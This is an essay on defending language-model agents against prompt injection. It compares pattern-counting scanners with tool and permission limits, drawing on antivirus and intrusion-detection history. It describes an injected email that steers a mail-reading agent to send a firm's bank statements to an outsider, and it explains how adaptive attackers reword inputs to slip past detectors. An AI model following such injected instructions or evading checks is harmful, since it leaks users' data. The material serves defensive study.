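# Counting known attacks versus measuring the remaining risk in language model defenses

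## What do the two kinds of defense do, and what is residual risk?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes more of it, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies now connect these models to other software so that they can also act. The combination is called an agent. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's tools into those that fetch information, such as a web search, and those that change something, such as sending an email or running a command. Each use of a tool is a tool call. The result is added to the model's input, and the model then chooses the next step.

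Language model agents are useful largely because they read web pages, documents and mail that their users have not read. Some of that text comes from people who want the agent to do something its user would never ask for. Developers defend against them in two main ways. An enumerating defense blocks whatever matches a stored or learned description of known attacks. A bounding defense restricts which actions or data flows are possible, whatever the input says. Vendors of enumerating defenses often advertise how many hundreds of detection patterns their products include. Whether a higher count means more safety depends on how much harm remains possible once the product is running. Security people call this residual risk, and it needs a careful definition.

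### One stream of text

In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and a badly written site runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which passes the visitor's text to the database as a value, so the database never runs it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". The developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page the agent has fetched form one sequence, and the model continues it.

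Developers use hidden tags to mark which text comes from the user and which from a tool, and they train the model to give tool output less authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how far models go by these tags. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each tag and trained small classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. Then, with one open model, they put a whole conversation under the user tag. Style outweighed the tag, as the classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being its reasoning and only 2% of being user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where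 it was highest.

Researchers have tried to build the missing separation between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) changes a token's embedding, the numbers that represent it inside the model, depending on whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. According to the paper, fine-tuning alone cannot enforce any separation in a standard model. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers can prevent SQL injection.

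An attack through this hole is a prompt injection: text in material the model reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions instead of the user's. A jailbreak is something else, an input by which the user gets a model to produce what its developer forbids. People mix the two up often enough that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) devoted a post to separating them. The difference lies in the parties. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user. A third party mounts the injection from a distance, by changing something the system will read, and the primary user is often the one who suffers. (NIST's full term for this is indirect prompt injection. Its "direct" variety, with the user as attacker, overlaps with jailbreaking.)

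A jailbreak usually succeeds as soon as the model writes the text the attacker wants. An attack through instructions injected into an email usually succeeds only if the agent then acts on them, so a defense can also stop it by blocking the action.

### An agent that reads the mail

A small firm might use an agent to read its incoming email each morning, summarise it and file a report in a shared folder. If the agent uses a standard mail connector, it can also search old messages and send new ones. A stranger could then send an email containing instructions for the agent to send the firm's bank statements to an outside address. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), a guide for ChatGPT users, describes almost the same scenario. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. In testing,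 the attack worked 50% of the time when the user made one particular request.

Suppose the firm puts an enumerating defense between the inbox and the model. The simplest is a scanner with a list of signatures, which are stored patterns that each identify one known attack or family of attacks. The list is a denylist, meaning that the scanner blocks any message that matches a signature before it reaches the model and lets everything else through. If the stranger's message matches none of the signatures, it reaches the model just as a supplier's invoice would, and the agent still has its send tool.

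A description of known attacks can be a list of phrases, but a classifier trained on thousands of past attacks also contains one, and the agent's own model may too. Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might ignore the malicious email. It may identify the email as outside data, or it may recognise a request it was trained to refuse. Identifying the email as data should also work against attacks nobody has seen before. A model that relies on recognising old attacks may miss new ones, and is in effect an enumerating defense. A guard is any checking component around the model, whether a rule set, a classifier or a second model acting as judge, and a product may stack several. OpenAI is sceptical of guards that try to sort malicious inputs from ordinary ones. It says that guards facing a well-developed attack have "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation".

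A bounding defense limits what the agent can do, whatever text the model reads. The firm removes the send tool and gives the agent an allowlist, which lets it read new mail and write one file to one folder, and forbids everything else. The stranger's message now reaches the model unfiltered. It may well mislead the model, which may even try to send the bank statements, but the surrounding software offers no tool call that can send data to a stranger. This limit doesn't depend on how an attack is phrased, so it also holds for phrasings that nobody has thought of yet. David C wants designers to put more weight on limits of this kind than on keeping bad content out, and passes on a rule of thumb that a model should have only a party's privileges while it handles text from that party. A stranger cannot search the firm's old mail, so an agent reading a stranger's message should not be able to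 either.

This may reduce utility, the share of legitimate tasks that a system still completes with its defenses on. An agent that only has to summarise and file loses no utility, but one that must also answer customers now fails at that task every time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defenses in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and found none that combined trustworthiness, utility and speed. Text filters needed few resources but failed against sophisticated attacks. Execution-level defenses could enforce strict boundaries, but they often used up to three times the baseline resources or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex work.

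### Scoring a defense

An invented example illustrates the usual measures. The firm receives 1,000 messages in a month, 10 of them malicious, and the scanner flags 8 of the malicious messages and 20 of the 990 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of attacks it flags, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, is about 2%. The model ignores one of the two malicious messages that get through and obeys the other. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, is therefore 10%.

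Researchers sometimes compute that rate per attacked task instead of per attempt, so the figure means little without its denominator. It also means little without the attacker's goal. For example, removing the send tool reduces the success rate for stealing bank statements to zero, but may not reduce the success rate for getting a false line into the morning report. The scanner's recall stays at 80% after the tool is removed.

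This assumes that none of the ten senders considered the scanner. An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defense and changes the attack to suit it, for instance by rewording the message and sending it again. NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* calls this threat shifting. A static benchmark cannot measure it, because testers collect the attacks before they test the defense and nobody rewrites the ones that fail.

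### Residual risk

NIST's glossary defines *residual risk* as the portion of "risk remaining after security measures have been applied." FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), a standard for quantifying security losses, defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". The frequency depends on how often an attacker acts within a given period and on the chance that the act causes a loss. That chance depends on the attacker's capability relative to the strength of the controls.

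For a language model with its defenses on, residual risk is then a function of four things: the attacker and their budget, the chance of success, the harm that success permits, and the period of use. In its simplest form,

expected loss over the period = N × p × h

where N is the number of attempts that the stated attacker can afford in the period, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds with the defenses on, and h is the average harm of a success.

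Suppose the stranger can send 50 messages a year, 2% of them work, and each leak of bank statements costs the firm $20,000. That is one successful attack a year, so the expected loss is $20,000 a year. A better scanner that halves p halves the loss. Removing the send tool lowers h instead, because a misled agent can then only spoil a report, which costs $500. Even if the firm then drops the scanner and p rises to 10%, the expected loss is $2,500 a year.

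The formula is crude. An average loss of $20,000 a year may mean a moderate loss every year or a ruinous one every fifty years, so the FAIR Institute allows analysts to state a probability instead, such as a 50% chance of losing more than $100,000 in the next 12 months. The value of p also depends on the attacker. Somebody who sends one text to a million inboxes has different odds of getting past the same scanner than somebody who wants this particular firm's statements and has a month to try. The usefulness of any risk assessment is also "bounded in time", as NIST's handbook puts it, because systems and threats change.

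### What a count contains

Given that definition, it seems odd that tools advertise how many detection patterns or rules they have. Sunglasses, a filter that scans what an agent reads, advertises 856 detection patterns in version 0.2.31. A directory listing for ClawGuard, a similar scanner, gives 245 patterns in its headline and 216 in its description, while its table of categories adds up to 224. Firmis' *Built-in Rules* has 287 detection rules, 82 of them rated critical. These counts illustrate the practice and are not evidence that the tools are good or bad. They also measure different things, since many of the Firmis rules look for weaknesses in an agent's code and settings, such as a switch that skips authentication, and have little to do with the content of a stranger's email.

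A pattern count is the number of detection patterns in a product. It doesn't specify an attacker, a period or a chance of success, and it would be the same whether or not the firm's agent could send out bank statements. The makers of Sunglasses report that their filter caught all 64 attacks in their own test set and wrongly flagged 1 of 12 harmless inputs. That is a false-positive rate of 8.3%, but so small a sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 40%. They list the filter's real-world recall as unknown and warn that it will miss a new family of attacks until they add patterns for it. Unlike the count of 856 patterns, the 64 out of 64 result gives some evidence about p, though only for kinds of attack the makers already knew.

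A higher pattern count could still go with lower risk, even though the count doesn't measure risk. Makers who add patterns every week probably watch attackers closely, and more patterns should catch more of the attacks that unskilled attackers copy from one another. But fifty narrow patterns can cover less than one broad one, a maker can split patterns to inflate the count, and an adaptive attacker needs only one phrasing that all 856 patterns miss. Adding patterns might even increase the risk, if they flag so much ordinary mail that the firm switches the scanner off.

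Much the same goes for a guard count, the number of guards placed around a model. Three guards that fail on the same messages protect no better than one, and NIST warns that detectors built on language models may fail together with the models they monitor. To find out how often any of this happens in practice, researchers would have to test products with different counts against the same stated attacker and measure the attacker's success rate against each.

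## What did antivirus signatures achieve, and where did they fail?

Antivirus companies counted signatures long before anyone sold detection patterns for language models, and there is some evidence of how their customers fared as the counts grew. Classic antivirus software checks each file on a computer against a denylist of known malicious programs, or malware.

### Making a signature

In *Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection*, Griffin, Schneider and colleagues describe how the antivirus company Symantec made signatures from captured malware in about 2008. Customers and competitors sent in malicious files, and analysts looked for a way to recognise each one. The simplest was a hash, a short number computed from the whole file. A hash almost never matches a harmless program, but it typically matches only one malicious file. The alternative was a string of bytes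 shared by several variants of the same malware. The researchers chose 48-byte strings for their automated system, Hancock. Shorter strings would have caught more malware, but they would also have matched more harmless software.

Symantec wanted a false positive rate below 0.1%, so it tested signatures against several terabytes of clean programs. Testing a signature written by hand took several hours, and an analyst who had to correct it then had to restart the test. The company then sent new signatures to hundreds of millions of users several dozen times a day.

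All of this happens after the malware has been released and somebody has caught a copy. The hours of testing probably matter less than the wait for a sample, which has no upper limit. If an attacker sends a program to only three companies and none of them notices, the analysts have nothing to work on. Griffin and colleagues report that attackers also prepare by testing new malware against popular antivirus products, which makes them adaptive attackers with as many attempts as they like.

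### Many files, few threats

Polymorphic malware changes its own bytes from copy to copy without changing what it does. Packing tools, which compress or scramble a program until it runs, have a similar effect. In 2009 Symantec saw nearly 90,000 unique variants of Zeus, a kit for stealing bank details, according to SecurityWeek's *Symantec unveils Global Internet Security Threat Report for 2009*. A count of samples would therefore include this one toolkit nearly 90,000 times.

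The number of signatures depends just as much on how broad each one is. In a test on 2,363 malware files, Hancock's strictest setting produced six string signatures that together covered 11.7% of the files, or about 276. Covering those files with hashes would have taken one signature per file. A company that replaced its hashes with strings could therefore cut its signature count by a factor of 46 without protecting its customers any less.

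Even so, Griffin and colleagues called Hancock's low coverage the biggest surprise of the project. The loosest setting covered less than 16% of those files. In a larger collection, Hancock skipped 59% of the files because it could not unpack them. The researchers suspected that malware authors had switched from a few families with many variants to many families with few variants each, so that each sample would keep working longer.

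### Cohen's theorem

Better engineering could have raised that coverage, but it could not have produced a perfect detector. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defines a virus as a program that infects others, meaning that it inserts a copy of itself, possibly an altered one, into them. He had already published a proof that no program can identify all viruses without error. The argument in Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) runs as follows:

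1. Suppose that a procedure D can examine any program and always answer correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Somebody writes a program, CV, that runs D on CV itself and acts on the answer.
3. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing. CV is then not a virus, and D is wrong.
4. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects other programs. CV is then a virus, and D is wrong again.
5. D is wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

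Detecting viruses by watching what programs do, instead of reading their code, runs into the same problem. Cohen's example is a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable programs. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus under his definition, though a legitimate one. Whether it does harm depends on its input, so a behavioural detector would have to judge the input, which is the same impossible task.

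Cohen's theorem excludes only a detector that is right about every possible program. Cohen points out that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, although any particular scheme can also be evaded by some virus. The theorem sets no minimum error rate, so a detector that erred on one file in a billion would be consistent with it. A detector may also catch every virus, provided that it flags some harmless programs too. The crudest such detector flags everything. A more useful one, an allowlist, flags everything except thirty programs that somebody has checked.

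Cohen also considered limiting what a machine can do. He saw no fundamental distinction between data and programs, much as David C sees none inside a language model. But if a system can only display files, no file can spread an infection through it. Cohen thought this restriction might be practical for a fixed mail system, but certainly not for software developers.

### Signature counts and infections

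Symantec wrote 20,254 new signatures in 2002. In 2008 it wrote more than 1.6 million, which Symantec (2009) put at more than 60% of all the signatures it had ever created. The company's next annual report gives 2,895,802 new signatures for 2009 and a total of 5,724,106, so Symantec wrote about half of all its signatures that year. Global Security Mag's *Cybercrime's Financial and Geographic Growth Shows No Slowdown* reports that Symantec also identified more than 240 million distinct new malicious programs in 2009, which works out to about 80 for every new signature.

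The total number of signatures doubled that year, and so did the volume of potential infections from the 50 most common threats. The new signatures may still have helped. The infection figures came from computers running Symantec's own products, so better detection could have raised them, and infections might have risen much more without the new signatures. But Symantec conceded that signature-based detection was "lagging behind the creation of malicious threats".

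Surveys of users don't depend on one vendor's sensors. In 2010, 31% of internet users in the EU reported losing information or time to a virus or similar infection in the past year, according to Eurostat's *Nearly one third of internet users in the EU27 caught a computer virus* (2011). By 2015 the share was 21%, according to MaltaToday's *Internet users in Malta among those most likely to have caught a computer virus in 2015*. Signatures may explain some of the decline, but it is hard to say how much. The share in 2015 ranged from 6% in the Netherlands to 41% in Croatia, though people in both countries could presumably install the same antivirus products. Surveys also miss infections that nobody notices.

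### Before the signature exists

A zero-day attack exploits a software flaw that nobody has publicly disclosed, so there is usually neither a patch nor a signature for it, and some of these attacks go unnoticed for a long time. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured how long they last, using records of the program files that 11 million real computers had downloaded since February 2008. When Symantec later linked a file to a known flaw, the researchers could look up when the file had first appeared and whether that was before the flaw became public.

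Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 not previously known to be zero-days. The shortest of these attacks had gone on for 19 days before disclosure and the longest for 30 months. The average was 312 days, and half lasted longer than about 8 months. They treat these durations as lower bounds, because some attacks may have begun before the records did. Their method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported in the same years, most of them because the malware was polymorphic.

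Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws each affected about a hundred computers or fewer, out of 11 million. After disclosure, attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000. Signatures usually arrive in time for these later attacks. They make the many attackers who reuse a published exploit less likely to succeed, but do little against an attacker who targets one company with an exploit nobody else has seen.

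### Ranum's thirty programs

In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), the firewall designer Marcus Ranum argued that the industry should list the legitimate programs on a machine and block everything else. The two ideas he considered dumbest were "default permit", which lets everything run unless something blocks it, and "enumerating badness", which tries to list everything that needs blocking. A typical antivirus package at the time detected more than 75,000 viruses, while Ranum had installed about 30 legitimate programs on his machine. A list of those 30 would not grow as people wrote more viruses, and the industry estimates he cites put the number of new threats at 200 to 700 a month.

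Ranum persuaded one client to apply the same principle to a banking website. The client had wanted to divert known attacks away from the server. Instead, the system diverted every request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses. Ranum says the site held up well, though this is one anecdote from the consultant who recommended the design.

Comparing 75,000 with 30 is a little unfair, because it sets the whole world's viruses against one man's programs. A list of the whole world's legitimate programs would also be very long, but Ranum doesn't need one, because each machine needs only a list of the programs it runs. The difficulty is that somebody has to write and update each list.

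Ranum's critics questioned whether allowlists were practical. Daniel Miessler, a security writer, liked the idea but saw nothing practical in it for ordinary administrators, who look after systems they did not write and can barely get patches installed. Carey Nachenberg of Symantec, which sold antivirus software, made a similar point in eWeek's *Will the Antivirus Market Be Challenged or Complimented By Whitelisting?* He said users install millions of legitimate applications a day from hundreds of thousands of vendors, so the average company could hardly maintain a complete allowlist. Ranum had expected the objection, and asked how anyone could be a chief technology officer without knowing what the company's technology was doing. Gary McGraw, who took Ranum's side in a column for *IT Architect* (2005), conceded that an allowlist works only if its author understands well what people need to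 do their jobs.

Experience since then suggests that the critics were right about the burden of allowlisting. The Australian government's cyber security agency, ASD, recommends eight basic protections, including application allowlisting, which it calls application control. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026) reports that 22% of government entities reached the second maturity level on all eight. Many agencies have had to meet that level since July 2022, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*. The 22% figure doesn't measure allowlisting separately, but Information Age's *Govt agencies fail to report cyber incidents* names application control among the areas where agencies lag most.

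Allowlists have done better where a machine's job hardly changes or where someone other than the user maintains the list. Bruce Schneier (2011), in *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, gives the examples of computers in hotel lobbies and the iPhone. Nachenberg assumed that the list had to keep up with whatever users installed, but the iPhone runs only what Apple has approved. Schneier objected that this security reduced users' liberty, but he admitted that it hadn't seemed to hurt sales.

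An up-to-date allowlist still leaves a gap, because attackers can misuse the programs on it. In *Is Antivirus Dead?*, an earlier exchange with Ranum, Schneier gave the example of macro viruses, small programs inside Word documents. The allowlist includes Word but doesn't cover documents. A Texas bank that had replaced all its antivirus software with an allowlist told TechNewsWorld that the worst exploit in the world could not run there unless it was on the list. That is true of separate programs, but not necessarily of code that a permitted program runs for an attacker.

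### What the industry added, and what signatures still do well

By 2010 Symantec itself was advising customers to use other methods alongside signatures. One was behaviour monitoring, which tracks what a program does as it runs. Altering the program's bytes doesn't help an attacker evade this monitoring, but Cohen had warned in 1984 that an attacker who knows the alarm threshold can keep the virus's activity below it.

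Another was reputation, which scores an unfamiliar file using data from millions of customers, including how common the file is. Polymorphism then works against the attacker, because a file found on only one computer looks suspicious. Of the threats that Symantec's reputation system stopped in 2009, about 57% were singletons, files that turned up only once. A hash signature for such a file would protect nobody else. Presumably, a small developer's new program can also look suspicious because it is rare.

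Companies kept their signatures alongside these methods, for good reasons. Signature scanning was still the dominant method when Griffin and colleagues wrote, because it so rarely flagged harmless programs. In 2008 Symantec's signatures helped block an average of more than 245 million attempted attacks a month. Old attacks also stay in circulation. Bilge and Dumitras found that 58% of the signatures linked to the 18 flaws they studied were still detecting attacks when they wrote, in some cases more than three years after disclosure. Schneier considered antivirus software neither necessary nor sufficient for security, but he kept his own because it was cheap, easy and effective. A signature for a specific virus also identifies the infection, which helps with repair because, as Cohen noted, precise removal depends on precise detection.

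## What did intrusion detection show about rules and false alarms?

A network intrusion detection system checks the traffic between computers, rather than files as antivirus software does, and raises an alert when some of it resembles an attack. Most of these systems also rely on lists of known attacks. Researchers have run old lists against newer attacks and measured how many they caught. Many of those tests used Snort, a free program from 1998 that Cisco also builds into its firewalls.

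### How a rule matches traffic

Computers send data over a network in small pieces called packets. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, describe how most commercial systems of the time handled them:

1. A monitor copies every packet that passes, without delaying any of them.
2. It decodes the packets and reassembles each connection, so that it has, for example, the full text of a web request.
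3. It searches the result for the patterns in its signatures. In most cases a pattern is just a short string of characters.
4. If something matches, it alerts an administrator. Some systems also close the connection.

Signatures in Snort are called rules. A rule can describe either one exploit, which is a particular piece of attack code, or the vulnerability, which is the flaw that the code takes advantage of. Suppose a mail server crashes whenever a sender's name is longer than 200 characters. A rule for one exploit might match a sequence of bytes from that exploit, so an attacker can get past it by changing those bytes. A rule for the vulnerability flags every name longer than 200 characters, so it also catches exploits that nobody has written yet.

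In *Re: Zero day attack protection*, a post to the Snort mailing list, Joel Esler (2013) wrote that his colleagues at Sourcefire "quite often" came across vulnerabilities that an existing rule covered. When they did, they added a reference to that rule. The list of vulnerabilities that Snort covered could therefore grow while the number of rules stayed the same.

But as with Symantec's byte strings, a broader rule also matches more harmless traffic. According to Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML* (2024), rule writers therefore generally fit a rule tightly to a known exploit. Finding the right balance takes a lot of trial and error, and concern about false positives often means that only the tight rules are used.

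The small firm's email agent has no obvious equivalent of the 200-character limit. It is vulnerable because the model may follow instructions in a stranger's text. A rule covering that vulnerability would have to match every email that asks for something, including a customer's request for another copy of an invoice. Patterns for prompt injection are therefore probably closer to rules for single exploits, or at best for families of exploits.

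### Old rules and new attacks

Signatures can detect some zero-day attacks, although people often say they cannot. Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, ran 356 severe attacks against Snort with an old official rule set. Snort detected an average of 17% of the 183 attacks that were newer than the rules, and 54% of the 173 that were old enough to have been known when the rules were written.

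So the common claim is false, but the rules also missed nearly half of the attacks they could have covered. The new attacks they caught shared features with old ones. Some requested files or commands that the rules already treated as sensitive. Others contained a run of instructions that do nothing, a common filler in attack code, or interacted with a login mechanism. Holm also examined how easily attackers could evade these rules and how often the rules raised false alarms, and conservatively estimated that they detect 8.2% of new attacks. That is probably the better figure for an adaptive attacker.

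Researchers later ran a larger test on a network operated by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, with 1,143 attack attempts and 12 Snort rule sets from 2011 to 2019. With default settings, rule sets from the supplier Emerging Threats raised a top-priority alert for 39% of the attempts, and Sourcefire's did so for 31%. Both suppliers ship many rules switched off. Switching them all on raised the rates to 87% and 74%, but also produced 255% more alerts on 544 recordings of harmless traffic. Across the rule sets, detection and false alarms rose together, with a correlation of 0.81.

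In the same test, detection was about 12 percentage points higher when the rules were newer than the attack. It was also higher when a rule cited the vulnerability, at roughly 70%, compared with 56% when none did. But for one well-known Windows flaw, the default Emerging Threats rules that cited it detected only 2 of the 172 variations tested. A few general rules made a large difference to the detection rate. The attacks were run mostly against simulated targets and without encryption. They all came from a public toolkit, so rules might do worse against an attacker with private tools.

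Specialists also seem to think that updated signatures matter less than one might expect. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of Intrusion Detection Systems in Operation through Domain Experts*, Sommestad, Holm and colleagues (2014) asked 165 specialists to judge 24 scenarios. The specialists considered having a detection system at all most important, followed by tuning it to its environment. An updated signature database mattered less to them than whether the vulnerability was well known and had a patch. These are opinions, not measurements, but the Swedish results also suggest that the choice of active rules matters a great deal.

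Rules also tend to arrive late. *Analysis of update delays in Signature-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Gascon, Orfila and Blasco, 2011) found that Snort rules generally appeared within 100 days of a vulnerability's disclosure, but typically after the software maker's patch. Such a rule mainly helps people who haven't installed the patch. Users can't install a patch for prompt injection, so a late detection pattern may be relatively more useful against it.

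### One real alarm in a hundred

An administrator gets more false alarms for each real one when attacks are rarer. Axelsson used Bayes' rule to work out the consequences in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

Let M mean that an input is malicious and A that the detector raises an alarm. Recall is then P(A | M), the probability of an alarm given a malicious input, and the false positive rate is P(A | not M). Somebody looking at an alarm wants to know the reverse, P(M | A), the probability that the input is malicious given the alarm. There are two ways to write the probability that an input is malicious and also sets off the alarm:

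P(A) × P(M | A) = P(M) × P(A | M)

Alarms come from both malicious and harmless inputs, so

P(A) = P(M) × P(A | M) + P(not M) × P(A | not M)

Dividing the first equation by P(A) gives Bayes' rule:

P(M | A) = P(M) × P(A | M) / [P(M) × P(A | M) + P(not M) × P(A | not M)]

Suppose that one input in 10,000 is malicious, recall is 99% and the false positive rate is 1%. Then

P(M | A) = (0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

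If 100 of a million inputs are malicious, a detector might flag 99 of them along with 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones. That makes 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Axelsson uses the same figures for a medical test and admits that the answer surprised him. People tend to forget how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Better recall hardly helps, because 99% of the alarms would still be false even if the detector caught every attack. Reducing the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms real. As a rule of thumb, a detector with high recall reaches that point only when its false positive rate is as low as the share of inputs that are malicious. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure either, since a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% of these inputs correctly.

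For a small computer network, Axelsson assumed 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. One false alarm per 1,000 events would mean 100 false alarms a day, and at best 2% of alarms would be real. He thought nobody would care about the alarm at that rate. His target was one false alarm per 100,000 events. If the detector also caught 70% of intrusions, 58% of alarms would then be real. Several of the systems he reviewed raised false alarms at 10 to 1,000 times his target rate.

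These calculations rest on an assumed number of intrusions, which Axelsson called subjective, but Snort has produced similar results in practice. When it monitored one university's web server, 96% of its alerts were false. In a cyber security exercise, where attacks are presumably much more common than usual, over 98% were false.

### False alarms in the firm's inbox

In the earlier example, 8 of the scanner's 28 alarms were real, a share that high only because one message in a hundred was malicious. If one message in 10,000 were malicious, the better scanner, with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, would raise about ten false alarms a month on the firm's 1,000 messages. The firm would receive an attack roughly once every ten months.

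If the scanner blocks whatever it flags, the firm loses ten ordinary messages a month, some of which may be orders. If an employee reviews the flagged messages instead, that person sees about a hundred harmless ones for every malicious one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for computer networks, where acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring the alarms makes the system useless.

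Reviewing a hundred false alarms for each attack may still be worthwhile. At a minute each, the reviews take less than two hours, which costs far less in wages than a $20,000 leak. It is harder to know whether the employee will still read carefully after ten months of false alarms. Axelsson cites research on operators of power stations and paper mills which suggests that most people lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false, and here about 99% are.

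If the agent reads more than email, the firm might run the same scanner on every web page, document and tool result. That could multiply the harmless inputs by a hundred without attracting more attackers, so a smaller share of the alarms would be real.

### When the detector and the target disagree

Ptacek and Newsham showed that a network monitor, unlike the detectors discussed so far, can end up with a different version of the input than its target has. The monitor is a separate machine that has to predict from its copies of the packets what the receiving computer will do with them, and the packets don't contain enough information for that. One operating system may accept a damaged packet that another discards, and a computer that is short of memory may drop a packet that the monitor has already processed.

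An attacker who understands these differences can make the monitor inspect something other than what the target receives. Ptacek and Newsham tried several kinds of these attacks on four of the most popular detection systems, and all four were vulnerable to every kind. More rules would not have solved the problem, because even a perfect rule fails if the monitor applies it to the wrong text. They also pointed out that a passive monitor fails open, meaning that if it crashes, traffic keeps flowing unchecked.

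The firm's scanner and agent could likewise process the same message differently. The scanner might read only the body while the agent also opens the attachment, or it might be a small classifier that misses meaning the agent's larger model picks up. Limits on tool calls are less prone to this mismatch, at least if the same software both checks and executes each call.

### Looking for the unusual

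Anomaly detection was the obvious way to catch attacks that had no signature. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags everything else, so it needs no description of an attack. Researchers have worked on it for decades, but few companies have relied on it. Gascon and colleagues report that only about 10% of enterprises made advanced use of their detection systems, by writing their own signatures and using anomaly detection. They blame mainly false alarms, but also the difficulty of keeping the description of normal behaviour up to date. An attacker may also be able to gradually teach the system to treat malicious activity as normal.

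Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave a fuller explanation in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things it has never seen. It also works best where mistakes do little harm. An online shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but in intrusion detection every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single missed attack can be a disaster. Network traffic also varies so much that unusual events are common, and most are harmless. When a detector flags something, the analyst learns only that it is unusual and still has to find out whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson still supported using machine learning, but advised researchers to aim it at narrower, well-understood threats.

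Nearly a decade later, *Analyzing Root Causes of Intrusion Detection False-Negatives* (2019) still described anomaly detection as facing many obstacles. Cisco has since added a classifier to Snort that is closer to what Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could do. Cisco trains it on both malicious and harmless traffic so that it recognises new variants of known kinds of attack. It is still an enumerating defense. Cisco reports a high detection rate on simulated attacks, but Snort already had a handwritten signature for every attack in that test. The test therefore provides little evidence of how many new variants the classifier would catch.

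### An early benchmark

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The evaluation was the largest of its kind and gave researchers a shared set of test data. To protect privacy, the laboratory generated both the attacks and the ordinary traffic artificially. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh argued that nobody had shown that results on this data would hold on a real network.

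McHugh's main complaint was that the laboratory had published no evidence that its artificial traffic would cause as many false alarms as ordinary traffic does. Real networks carry a lot of strange but harmless traffic, such as floods of packets from badly written software that look just like an attack. As far as he could tell, the test data had none of this. It also seemed to contain surprisingly little traffic, a few tens of kilobits per second for a site with supposedly hundreds of workstations. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500 kilobits per second.

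The attacks were unrealistic too. In practice, attackers probe networks for weaknesses far more often than they do anything else, but the laboratory used similar numbers of probes and other attacks. An overall detection rate for that mixture could hardly predict performance in the field. Most break-in attempts targeted only a few machines. Developers had seven weeks of labelled training data and ran the evaluations of their own systems, so they could have cut false alarms by ignoring the other machines. McHugh didn't accuse anyone of doing so, but he noted that it would have been easy and within the letter of the rules.

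Axelsson observed that detection rates in the 1998 evaluation fell sharply on attacks the developers had not seen. False alarms did not increase to match, and he suspected this was because the ordinary traffic had stayed the same between training and testing. Static benchmarks for language model defenses can mislead in much the same way.

McHugh conceded that the artificial data might not have affected the results, but he thought it was up to the experimenters to show this. He also passed on a warning from Stephen Moshier, an early researcher on detecting spoken words in recordings. Moshier had found that the results of comparisons between techniques changed when he switched test sets, and became consistent only after he made the test set much larger.

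## How do detectors for language models work, and what happens when attackers adapt?

Developers who put a detector in front of a language model mostly choose rules, a small trained classifier or a second language model acting as judge. The small firm could put any of these between its inbox and its agent. The makers of these detectors usually test them on fixed collections of attacks, much as Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detection systems, so most published scores measure performance only against attackers who don't adapt.

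### Regular-expression rules

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings, such as every text in which a number follows the word "invoice". A rule-based detector checks an input against a list of these expressions and reports which ones match. Many tools also give each rule a severity and combine the severities of all matches. The operator sets how severe a match must be before the tool blocks the input. Rules take very little compute because they need no model, and the operator can look up which rule matched.

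Rules have trouble with attacks that use different words. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, ran the rules of prompt-shield, the author's own open-source detector, against 8,276 attacks from three academic collections. None of these attacks had influenced the design of the rules. They caught 64% of the attacks in one collection, 55% in another and 85% in the third. (For one other rule-based scanner, *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) reports a recall of only about 25%.)

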